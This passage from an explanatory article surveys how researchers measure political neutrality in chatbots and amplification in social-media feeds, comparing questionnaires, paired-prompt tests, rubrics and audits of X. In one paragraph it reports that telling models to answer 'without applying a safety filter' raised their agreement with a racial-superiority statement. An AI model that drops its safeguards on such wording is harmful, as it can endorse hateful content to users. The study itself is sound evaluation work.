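The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the probability that people in group g give it. This formula applies the proportional standard to repeated answers, which is useful for simulating a survey but would be an odd rule for giving advice. In the congestion example, a chatbot could match the city perfectly by recommending the charge to 60 users in every 100, buses to 30 and no change to 10. Each user would hear one view and would not know that the chatbot had told others something different.

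That chatbot would get a perfect distributional score and an Overton recall of one third on every answer. A chatbot that always described all three views would get full Overton recall but a low distributional score. The two measures can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders, so an auditor's finding of "pluralism" means little unless the auditor specifies which kind. The distinction also affects how to interpret Sorensen and colleagues' finding that the usual training to make models helpful and safe may reduce distributional pluralism. This could mean that a model has started to favour one opinion, or that it has stopped choosing an opinion at random.

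The distributional standard also requires choosing a population whose views the system should match. The choice is obvious for a national survey, but Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general chatbot like ChatGPT should represent. Its users, the citizens of the user's country and the world's population would give very different targets on a topic like gun ownership. For many open-ended questions, no survey data exist.

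### Is neutrality impossible?

The US government has its own definition of ideological neutrality for the AI it buys, so it matters whether any system can be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that none can, but that developers can approximate neutrality.

One reason they give is that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. They also argue that moderate views are political positions, so the middle of the political spectrum is not neutral, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that no one can verify neutrality because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They see technical obstacles too, since people with biases write the training data and rate the answers. Output also varies, so a model that is neutral on average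 may still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Most of these arguments are convincing against neutrality of effect, which means leaving the balance of opinion unchanged, but they are weaker against neutrality of treatment. A chatbot doesn't need to find the centre of the abortion debate to write equally careful essays for both sides, and an auditor can compare the essays without knowing their consequences or anyone's intentions. The auditor can account for random variation by collecting many answers and reporting a margin of error. The argument about values also applies to treatment, because somebody must still decide which requests deserve equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

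The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Building on this view, one paper proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a system can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and disclose the bias. Across many answers, it can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leanings, or publish an account of its biases. Finally, a market can offer systems with different biases. Each approach has a drawback. For instance, if a chatbot refuses political questions, members of a minority may not find out what their rights are.

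Techniques for approximating neutrality can conflict. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer about rent control, whereas one that mirrors its users gives them different answers. An auditor therefore needs a more specific standard than "neutrality" to decide which behaviour to reward.

Fisher and colleagues also tested part of their framework on four models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each type of question, they chose the response they considered appropriate and counted how often the models gave it. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing its bias in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers on only 75% of a small sample.

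The questions about human rights are more revealing than the rankings. Fisher and colleagues decided that a model should answer these directly, so giving several views on 68.8% of them counted against Claude. That decision came from the researchers' own judgement about which questions are open, and they describe their choices as subjective. Many readers will agree that a chatbot needn't present both sides of whether slavery is wrong, but a government that disputed one of the human rights in the test could run it with a different answer key and get a different ranking.

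A system can be closer to neutrality only if people agree where neutrality is. Suppose the congestion chatbot changed its shares from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30. Its distance from the equal standard would fall from 0.17 to 0.07, but its distance from the proportional one would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, so whether it had become more neutral would depend on the standard. A change from 90/5/5 to 50/30/20, however, would bring it much closer to both. An auditor can therefore report a gross imbalance without choosing between these two standards, but for smaller differences the auditor has to choose one and defend it.

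## How is a chatbot tested for treating opposing views alike?

The simplest way to test a chatbot's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Researchers also ask chatbots to write essays for opposing sides, answer angry questions about immigration and analyse conflicts between countries. The same chatbot can do very well on one kind of test and badly on another, because the tests measure different things.

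### Questionnaires

In the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001, respondents rate 62 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The quiz costs almost nothing to run on a chatbot, and it gives the result as a dot on an easy-to-read chart.

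Early studies usually placed chatbots on the political left. Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Five base models, which had not had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, showed no such lean, but their answers were often incoherent.

However, few people ask a chatbot to tick boxes. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often took different positions when they could answer in their own words, according to *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). The quiz is therefore a doubtful measure of what users read.

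The result also depends on how researchers give the quiz. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They used 300 configurations that varied the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and several other details. Most models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average, so wording alone doesn't explain the earlier results. But changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

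Some wordings had much larger effects. One version of the instructions told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This raised their agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-option scale, in a variant of the test where models answered freely before choosing an option.

The scoring formula is also a problem. It is secret, so Debevc and colleagues worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the quiz's website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one, about multinationals and monopolies, affects neither. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would look economically centrist but clearly authoritarian, scoring +4.36 on the social axis.

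Researchers can remove this error by reversing the options in some runs and averaging the results, but then a model that ignores the statements scores exactly in the centre. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models, scored near the centre, and its individual answers pointed towards the libertarian left 50% of the time, the rate that guessing would produce. An auditor who looked only at the coordinates might have mistaken it for the most moderate model in the study.

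A model that does respond to the statements can also move to the centre without changing sides. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of its economic answers that began with "strongly" fell from 61% to 21%. The share that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, so the model mostly gave milder versions of the same answers.

A chatbot's position on a political chart, even if accurate, reveals little about how it treats its users. A left-wing debating coach may prepare conservative students just as well as socialist ones, and a chatbot with political leanings could also help both sides equally well. To find out, the auditor has to ask the chatbot to help each side.

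### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor sends two requests on one topic from opposing sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers for even-handedness by comparing their depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would score poorly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got bullet points. The grader also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to answer.

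Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Anthropic treats these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. All six models date from 2025, and their developers have released newer ones.

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5 might have scored higher with a suitable prompt, although Gemini came first without one. The topics were mostly American, and each counted equally regardless of how much voters care about it. The test covered only single replies, not long conversations.

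What counts as a good score on opposing views is less clear. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude considers counterarguments more often. But someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments. Röttger and colleagues treat unrequested caveats as a mild distortion of what the user asked for, so a caveat that earns credit in Anthropic's test can count as a fault in theirs.

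An even-handedness percentage also hides which side gets the worse help. Suppose two chatbots are each even-handed in 90 of 100 pairs. In the other ten, the first always helps the left more, while the second helps each side more five times. The second looks careless and the first looks biased, but both score 90%. An auditor can tell them apart by also reporting the tilt:

tilt = (pairs that favour the left − pairs that favour the right) ÷ all pairs

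The first chatbot has a tilt of 0.10 and the second a tilt of zero.

A harder problem is that paired requests differ in more than their politics. If the evidence on rent control favors one side, a grader who compares the strength of the evidence in the two responses may mark down a chatbot for reporting it accurately.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a narrower test. Each prompt describes one country violating international law against another, in a place with an invented name such as Eastville. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two countries and changes nothing else, so the legal analysis should stay the same. A model grader checks the two answers for five kinds of difference, such as loaded wording or a change in who gets the blame, and scores each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 15.

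Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also included control pairs of fictional countries or countries with no prominent recent conflict, such as France and Germany. The model Qwen3.5-122B averaged 4.96 for countries in conflict or political tension and about 2.85 for the controls, so more than half of its raw score appeared even where politics was an unlikely cause. All seven open-weight models did worse on the countries in conflict or tension than on the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. For some models, much of this difference arose because they refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

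Left-right tests would benefit from a similar control. The auditor could request an essay for the same side twice, wording the request slightly differently each time, and record how often the grader calls the two essays uneven. If that happened in 5% of cases, a chatbot that scored 95% on opposing pairs would be about as even-handed as the test could show. The score differences between Anthropic's top four models might then not reflect any real difference in even-handedness.

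### Scoring each answer against a rubric

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version of a question on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't protecting the border.

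A model grader checks the answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an open question when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Bias appeared mainly in replies to the charged prompts, and the liberal ones had a stronger effect than the conservative ones.

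Grading each answer against a rubric can reveal faults that comparing answers to paired prompts misses. If a chatbot echoes every user's anger, left or right, a grader who compares the two answers may find them even, while one who uses the rubric would mark both down. But if a chatbot writes a competent essay for one side and a brilliant one for the other, a grader who sees them separately may miss the unequal treatment.

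OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. The figure is small partly because it counts all responses, including recipes, computer code and holiday plans, which offer few opportunities for political bias. If bias occurs only in political answers, a reader who wants to know how often those are biased has to divide:

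biased share of political answers = biased share of all answers ÷ political share of all answers

The table shows the most that 0.01% could mean for different amounts of political use.

| Political share of all answers | Largest possible share of political answers that are biased |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, but it doesn't give the share of questions that are political, so readers can't tell which row applies. An auditor of political fairness should ask for the rate among political answers alone, because including nonpolitical answers can hide how often the political ones are biased.

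### Writing tasks without a side

Many users ask for a text on a political subject without saying which side to take. To study such requests, Röttger and colleagues collected writing requests from real conversations and removed the topics. For example, they turned one user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment into a template for a "poeem" on any topic, keeping the misspelling. They combined 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each framed in three ways (for example, "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), to produce 2.49 million prompts.

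For their own experiments, they used a smaller set with 1,000 of the templates. A model grader rated each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. They counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fell into one category.

The results are from November 2024 and are now out of date. When the request was neutral, all eight models showed a clear tendency on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini showed a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it consistently took a side. Some of this side-taking is welcome, since the issues included domestic violence and the Holocaust. But the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

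Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, on a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour). On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voter data came from volunteers on the website iSideWith, and 20 issues may not represent American politics. The comparison also doesn't explain why the models were closer to Democrats. A model may support same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to be fair and kind, without regard to party.

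*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular Swedish voter guides, with 77 of the templates and three framings. They sent the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models, 148,302 in all.

With neutral framing, OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced or descriptive texts on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model. Grok 4.3 did so on only nine issues and mostly wrote "only pro" texts on 50. "Pro" meant agreeing with the proposal, which could be left-wing or right-wing, so those 50 issues don't show that Grok leans left or right.

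The neutral framing may have favored one side, though. The paper's English example asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is a request for only one side. If the Swedish prompts did the same, an "only pro" essay is partly a result of the model following instructions, and a balanced essay is partly a result of it adding a side that the prompt didn't request. This could also explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals may have contributed to that result.

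Some of Grok's results are harder to explain this way. Its answers were more negative than the other models' about introducing a third legal gender, yet more positive about repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. They were more conservative than the other models' answers both when the proposal would extend a reform and when it would undo one.

The third-gender proposal also shows how an average can mislead. Grok wrote 11 texts that were only pro, one mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con. With scores from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con", its position is:

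(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Of Grok's 74 texts, 31 argued for one side without mentioning the other, 11 in favour and 20 against, so its average of −0.46 does not mean it was consistently mildly opposed. Two Swedes who asked for different kinds of text could have received opposite arguments.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The scale may also favour parties that give mild answers. Parties score 1 or 2 for or against each proposal, never zero, so a chatbot that was neutral on everything would appear closest to whichever party avoided strong answers.

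### Asking users

Researchers can also let readers decide what counts as bias. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed a large sample of Americans chatbots' answers to political questions and asked whether the answers seemed slanted. Harrison's 2025 article for Stanford, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. Many of the models could give a more neutral answer when prompted, and more users trusted it.

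This result is persuasive because readers in both parties perceived the slant, so it can't be explained by Republicans' views alone. But readers won't notice that an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard, and a person who sees a single answer doesn't know what the chatbot would have written for someone on the other side. Readers may also see a slant in an accurate account of evidence that mostly favors one side. User ratings therefore seem better suited to detecting a biased tone than a biased selection of facts.

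The Washington Post put the same questions to newer models. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter noted whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The right-wing social network Gab advertises its model, Arya, as conservative, but half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

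OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said that Claude normally has more space for context. Anthropic's objection is fair, since 30 words barely leave room for two arguments, and Westwood and his colleagues had allowed longer answers. Yet Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time under the same limit, so balance is possible, though difficult. The limit may also show what a model leaves out first when space is short.

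Gemini's score may also reflect false balance. When asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, it was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Many people would not consider that balanced, though it is if every view deserves equal space. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so an answer that omits them is not necessarily unfair.

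### Measuring coverage

The Post's method assumes that every question has two sides. A coverage score allows for more. It is the average, over a whole test, of Overton recall, the share of listed views that appear in an answer:

coverage = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (listed views that appear in answer i ÷ all views listed for question i)

N is the number of questions. In the congestion-charge example, 60% of residents supported the charge, 30% wanted more buses and 10% wanted no change. An answer that describes the first two views covers two of the three and scores 0.67. The auditor can also weight each view by its support, which gives this answer 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. An answer that leaves out only the view supporting the charge scores 0.67 without weights but 0.40 with them.

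The weighted score is the chance that a randomly chosen resident would find their own view in the answer. The unweighted score protects small groups better, because leaving out a view lowers the score by the same amount however few people hold it. Reporting both would show whether a chatbot mainly omits unpopular views.

The Post's results can serve as an example of coverage on a list with only two views, "left" and "right". An answer with both sides scores 1 and a one-sided answer scores 0.5. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, so its coverage is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.97. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers, so it gets about 0.79, and GPT-5.5 gets at most 0.60. These scores are closer together than the original percentages because even a chatbot that never mentions the other side scores 0.5 on a two-view list.

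Coverage also does not show which side a chatbot favors, so one that always argued for the left would score the same as one that always argued for the right. Like Overton recall, it does not measure how much space each view gets. A grader may accept a caricature of a view unless people who hold that view check the answers.

### Other languages and countries

Most of the best-known tests use English and American politics, but European researchers have often used voter guides from their own countries. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that several chatbots took a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election and landed at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The researchers say that colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have found the same. But voter guides are questionnaires too, and the chatbots might behave differently when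 writing for a user.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared languages directly by testing 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's own "for" and "against" passages. If a model's neutral text about AI regulation lies nearer to its "for" texts in Greek than in English, then what it presents as neutral depends on the language.

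This method needs no outside definition of the political centre, which helps when people disagree about where the centre is. For the same reason, it can show that a model's neutral point moved but not which position was fairer.

Language, including its interaction with the topic, explained 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, while everything connected with the choice of model explained 12%. Which language was more conservative depended on the topic. Some of the effect of language may come from the translations, because all the models received the same translated phrases.

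The systematic part made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic, by the same model, in the same language. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute these differences to the wording of the prompts, because the differences persisted when they removed the randomness in the models' word choice. A user who rephrases a request may therefore see a bigger change than one who switches to another chatbot. An auditor who tries one wording per topic learns very little about the model's usual behaviour.

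The same study included a paired test modelled on Anthropic's, in which the grader rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. Uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even, and all 11 models erred in the same direction. The grader counted a pair as even if the model declined both requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have received a perfect score. Under Anthropic's rubric, both answers should be helpful, so the two sets of percentages are hard to compare.

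In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. When the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. The Chinese model DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, including those about Tibet and Xinjiang, while most of the other models opposed it. Röttger and colleagues had found something similar in an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

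Alali and colleagues also report that the models almost always took a side. This is weaker evidence because some of the questions offered only two answers. A model that has to choose between "Turkey" and "Greece" in a dispute over islands can hardly give a balanced account, though it might well give one to a student who asked about the history of the dispute.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares three of the tests. The last two columns come from the Swedish study. The final column shows how much more often a model followed instructions to argue against a proposal than to argue for one, so a model that helped both sides equally would score zero.

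| Developer | Pairs graded even-handed (Anthropic) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) | Issues with mostly balanced texts, out of 107 (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Gap between following "against" and "for" instructions, in points (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.5 |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 3.8 |
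| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.3 |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 11 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 14.6 |

OpenAI's model has the worst result in every column except the one for balanced texts, where it is far ahead. Grok does well on equal help but comes last on balanced texts. Differences between model versions may explain some of this, but not all of it, because the last two columns cover the same versions.

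The explanation seems to be that Grok does what the prompt asks. It followed 93% of the instructions to argue for a proposal and 97% of the instructions to argue against one, so users on either side got the essay they wanted. When the prompt was supposed to be neutral, Grok still usually wrote a one-sided text. OpenAI's model followed 98% of the instructions to argue against a proposal but only 83% of those to argue for one. It was more inclined to add the other side, which counts in its favour in one column and against it in the next. (The gap concerns proposals of all political colours, so it does not show that either model favoured the left or the right.)

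This also makes Anthropic's ranking easier to understand. The order by size of gap is Grok, Gemini, Claude and then OpenAI's model. This is close to the order in the first column, even though the language, topics and most of the model versions were different. Both columns measure whether opposing requests get similar help. Their similar results are some evidence that the tests measure something real, though with only four developers the similarity could be a coincidence.

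The conflict over OpenAI between the Post and the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues is harder to resolve. The Post allowed 30 words, while the Swedish study allowed several hundred, which leaves much more room for caveats that balance a one-sided text. The Post counted left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, while the Swedish study counted agreement with a proposal. The Post's instructions also called the answer an "essay", which may have encouraged the models to argue for a position. The two tests also used different OpenAI models. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

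An auditor could separate the causes by putting both sets of questions to one model, first with a 30-word limit and then without. If GPT-5.5 became balanced in the longer answers, the Post's result would apply mainly to short answers, which still matter to people who read chatbots' replies on a phone. If it remained one-sided, length could not explain the result. The auditor would also have to decide whether to test with a user's history, because the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers lean slightly towards the user's party when its memory is on.

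The first and last columns show whether a company keeps a promise of equal help, and Grok does well on both. Grok does much worse on the other two, which an auditor needs for checking a promise of balanced answers to open questions. Averaging the four columns would put Grok somewhere in the middle and hide the most useful finding, that it argues well for either side but often doesn't mention the other one.

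## How is the amplification of viewpoints measured?

Auditors of a recommendation feed measure exposure, which is how often users see each side's posts. But exposure depends on more than the platform's software. If a fifth of the posts on someone's screen are conservative, that may be because they follow many conservatives, because conservatives post a lot, or because the software moved those posts up the screen. Auditors calculate amplification to separate the software's effect from the other causes.

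### The formula

amplification = (exposure under the system ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

If conservative posts make up 12% of the platform's feed and 10% of a chronological baseline feed, their amplification is 12 ÷ 10 − 1 = 0.20, or 20%. A score of zero means the system made no difference, and a negative score means it reduced exposure.

The table shows results for X, formerly Twitter, from November 2024. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared the platform's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. The last column is the baseline share multiplied by the amplification.

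| Content | Share of the chronological feed | Amplification | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +3.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −0.4 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +4.5 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +1.5 |

Toxic posts had the highest amplification, but the algorithm added only one or two of them per hundred posts. It added more than five political posts per hundred, although their amplification was the lowest of the four significant increases. An auditor should therefore report the baseline share next to the amplification. The ratio is also undefined when the baseline is zero, which can happen with rare content. On a given day, many accounts had no toxic posts in their chronological feed, so Morosini and colleagues used the difference in percentage points when they analysed single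 days.

Exposure can mean the number of people who see something or the number of times they see it. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) report that politically neutral accounts reached more people under Twitter's algorithm than in chronological order but got fewer views in total, based on feeds collected from users in February 2023. The algorithm therefore amplified these accounts when measured by people reached, but reduced their exposure when measured by total views.

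### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, 15 of which belong to supporters of Party A. These 15 post more than most people, so they supply 20% of the user's chronological feed. Party A's supporters write 10% of all posts on the platform and 30% of the day's most popular ones. They write 24% of the posts in the platform's algorithmic feed.

| Baseline | Party A's share | Amplification |
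|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20% | +20% |
| Followed accounts, each counted once | 15% | +60% |
| Random selection from all posts | 10% | +140% |
| Most popular posts, the same for everyone | 30% | −20% |

One auditor could report that the platform more than doubles Party A's exposure and another that the platform cuts it by a fifth, and both would be right because they are answering different questions.

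The chronological feed is the most common baseline, since many platforms offer one and it shows what a user would see after switching the algorithm off. But people who post often take up more of it, which is why Party A's share of the feed is larger than its share of followed accounts. It also usually leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X's For You feed includes them, so comparing the two feeds mixes the effect of adding posts with the effect of reordering them.

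Comparing a feed with a random selection from all posts gives a result that does not depend on whom the user follows. But this comparison counts the user's own choices as amplification, and outsiders rarely know everything that people posted. Comparing the feed with a ranking by popularity isolates the effect of personalization. If popularity itself favours one party, however, this comparison does not count that advantage as amplification.

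The platform may also have shaped the baseline. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, the test accounts chose whom to follow from a page of X's own suggestions, so X helped shape the Following feed. That feed already contained more than twice as much right-leaning content as left-leaning. X's suggestions, the accounts' assigned politics, or the news that week may explain some of this gap, but the amplification scores don't include it.

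Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, studied the effect of followed accounts more directly. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, they created 20 Twitter accounts, each initially following one Senate candidate. Half then followed people retweeted by accounts they already followed, and half followed people Twitter recommended. Twitter restricted two accounts. Among the other 18, the politics of the followed accounts predicted the slant of the feed better than anything else. The algorithm also shifted feeds slightly to the right for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts.

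### How auditors collect the data

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that platforms run on their own users. In the best-known one, which Huszár and colleagues published in 2022, Twitter kept about two million randomly chosen users on a chronological feed. According to a summary by Efstratiou and colleagues, the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the study found no sign that it amplified extreme groups. Elon Musk has changed the company a great deal since he bought it in October 2022, so the study describes an earlier Twitter, but it shows that a rightward tilt existed before he took over. The weakness of such experiments is that the company decides whether to run them and whether anyone sees the results.

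Outsiders often use test accounts instead. They can give two accounts identical interests and change one detail, which is impossible with real people. But this works only if the platform detects the interests each account is meant to have. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, had test accounts passively watch partisan videos, and TikTok hardly adapted to them. The accounts had to search for partisan channels and watch their videos, and even then 3 of 20 failed a check of whether their recommendations matched the intended politics. Without that check, an auditor might have concluded that TikTok doesn't tailor content to people's politics, when the accounts hadn't signalled their politics clearly enough.

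Users can also donate their data or install software that records what they see. Yan and Wu cite a study of data from 347 TikTok users, which found that following accounts and liking videos quickly narrowed what people saw. These data reflect real habits, but volunteers are rarely typical users. In the February 2023 Twitter sample, 76.7% of participants leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one.

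In a randomised trial, researchers assign real users to different feeds and later compare the groups. Apart from the platform's own experiments, this is the only one of these designs that can show whether a feed changes people's opinions. Such trials are expensive, and researchers who work without the platform's help must often rely on participants to say whether they stayed on the assigned feed.

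### An audit of X with 1,120 AI-run accounts

Test accounts used to follow simple scripts, such as liking every post with a certain hashtag. Morosini and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to run each account. It read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. On each account, the model played one of 14 characters based on US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. Each character had 80 accounts, which browsed X eight times a day from 5 to 28 November 2024 and split their time equally between its two feeds. The accounts received more than 200,000 posts in total.

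The audit's most useful results are the separate figures for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

| Content | Amplification for left-leaning accounts | Amplification for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

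Right-leaning content gained about equally in both groups, so X was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with. Left-leaning content gained nothing, even among left-leaning accounts. The overall figure of 39% for toxic content describes neither group, because the increase occurred only among left-leaning accounts. Perhaps the algorithm showed these accounts right-wing posts that provoked a reaction, but the audit didn't test this explanation.

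Morosini and colleagues also gave some copies of each character a different age, gender or location without changing how they behaved. On average, no difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For individual characters, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. The same change of age or gender seems to have raised exposure to some content for one character and lowered it for another, so averaging hid both effects. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because each group contained only 20 accounts.

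The audit has several weaknesses. All the accounts were new, and X may treat established users differently. GPT-4o was told to react to at least one post in five, which many people don't do, and its reactions influenced what X showed next. The 1,120 accounts represented only 14 characters, and another 14 might have produced noticeably different results. The data also come from the weeks around a presidential election two years ago.

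### An experiment with almost 5,000 users

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment with real users of X in the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Donald Trump, and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. Several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds.

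Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the algorithm amplified conservative posts by 19.9% and liberal posts by 3.1%. Posts from news organisations fell by 58%, and posts from political activists rose by 27%.

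The baselines in the two X studies leaned in opposite directions. The real users' chronological feeds contained more than twice as much liberal as conservative content, whereas the AI-run accounts' feeds contained more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content. Both studies still found that the algorithm favoured the right compared with the baseline, which makes the direction of the effect more credible. A viewpoint can be amplified without becoming dominant, since the real users still saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones with the algorithm on.

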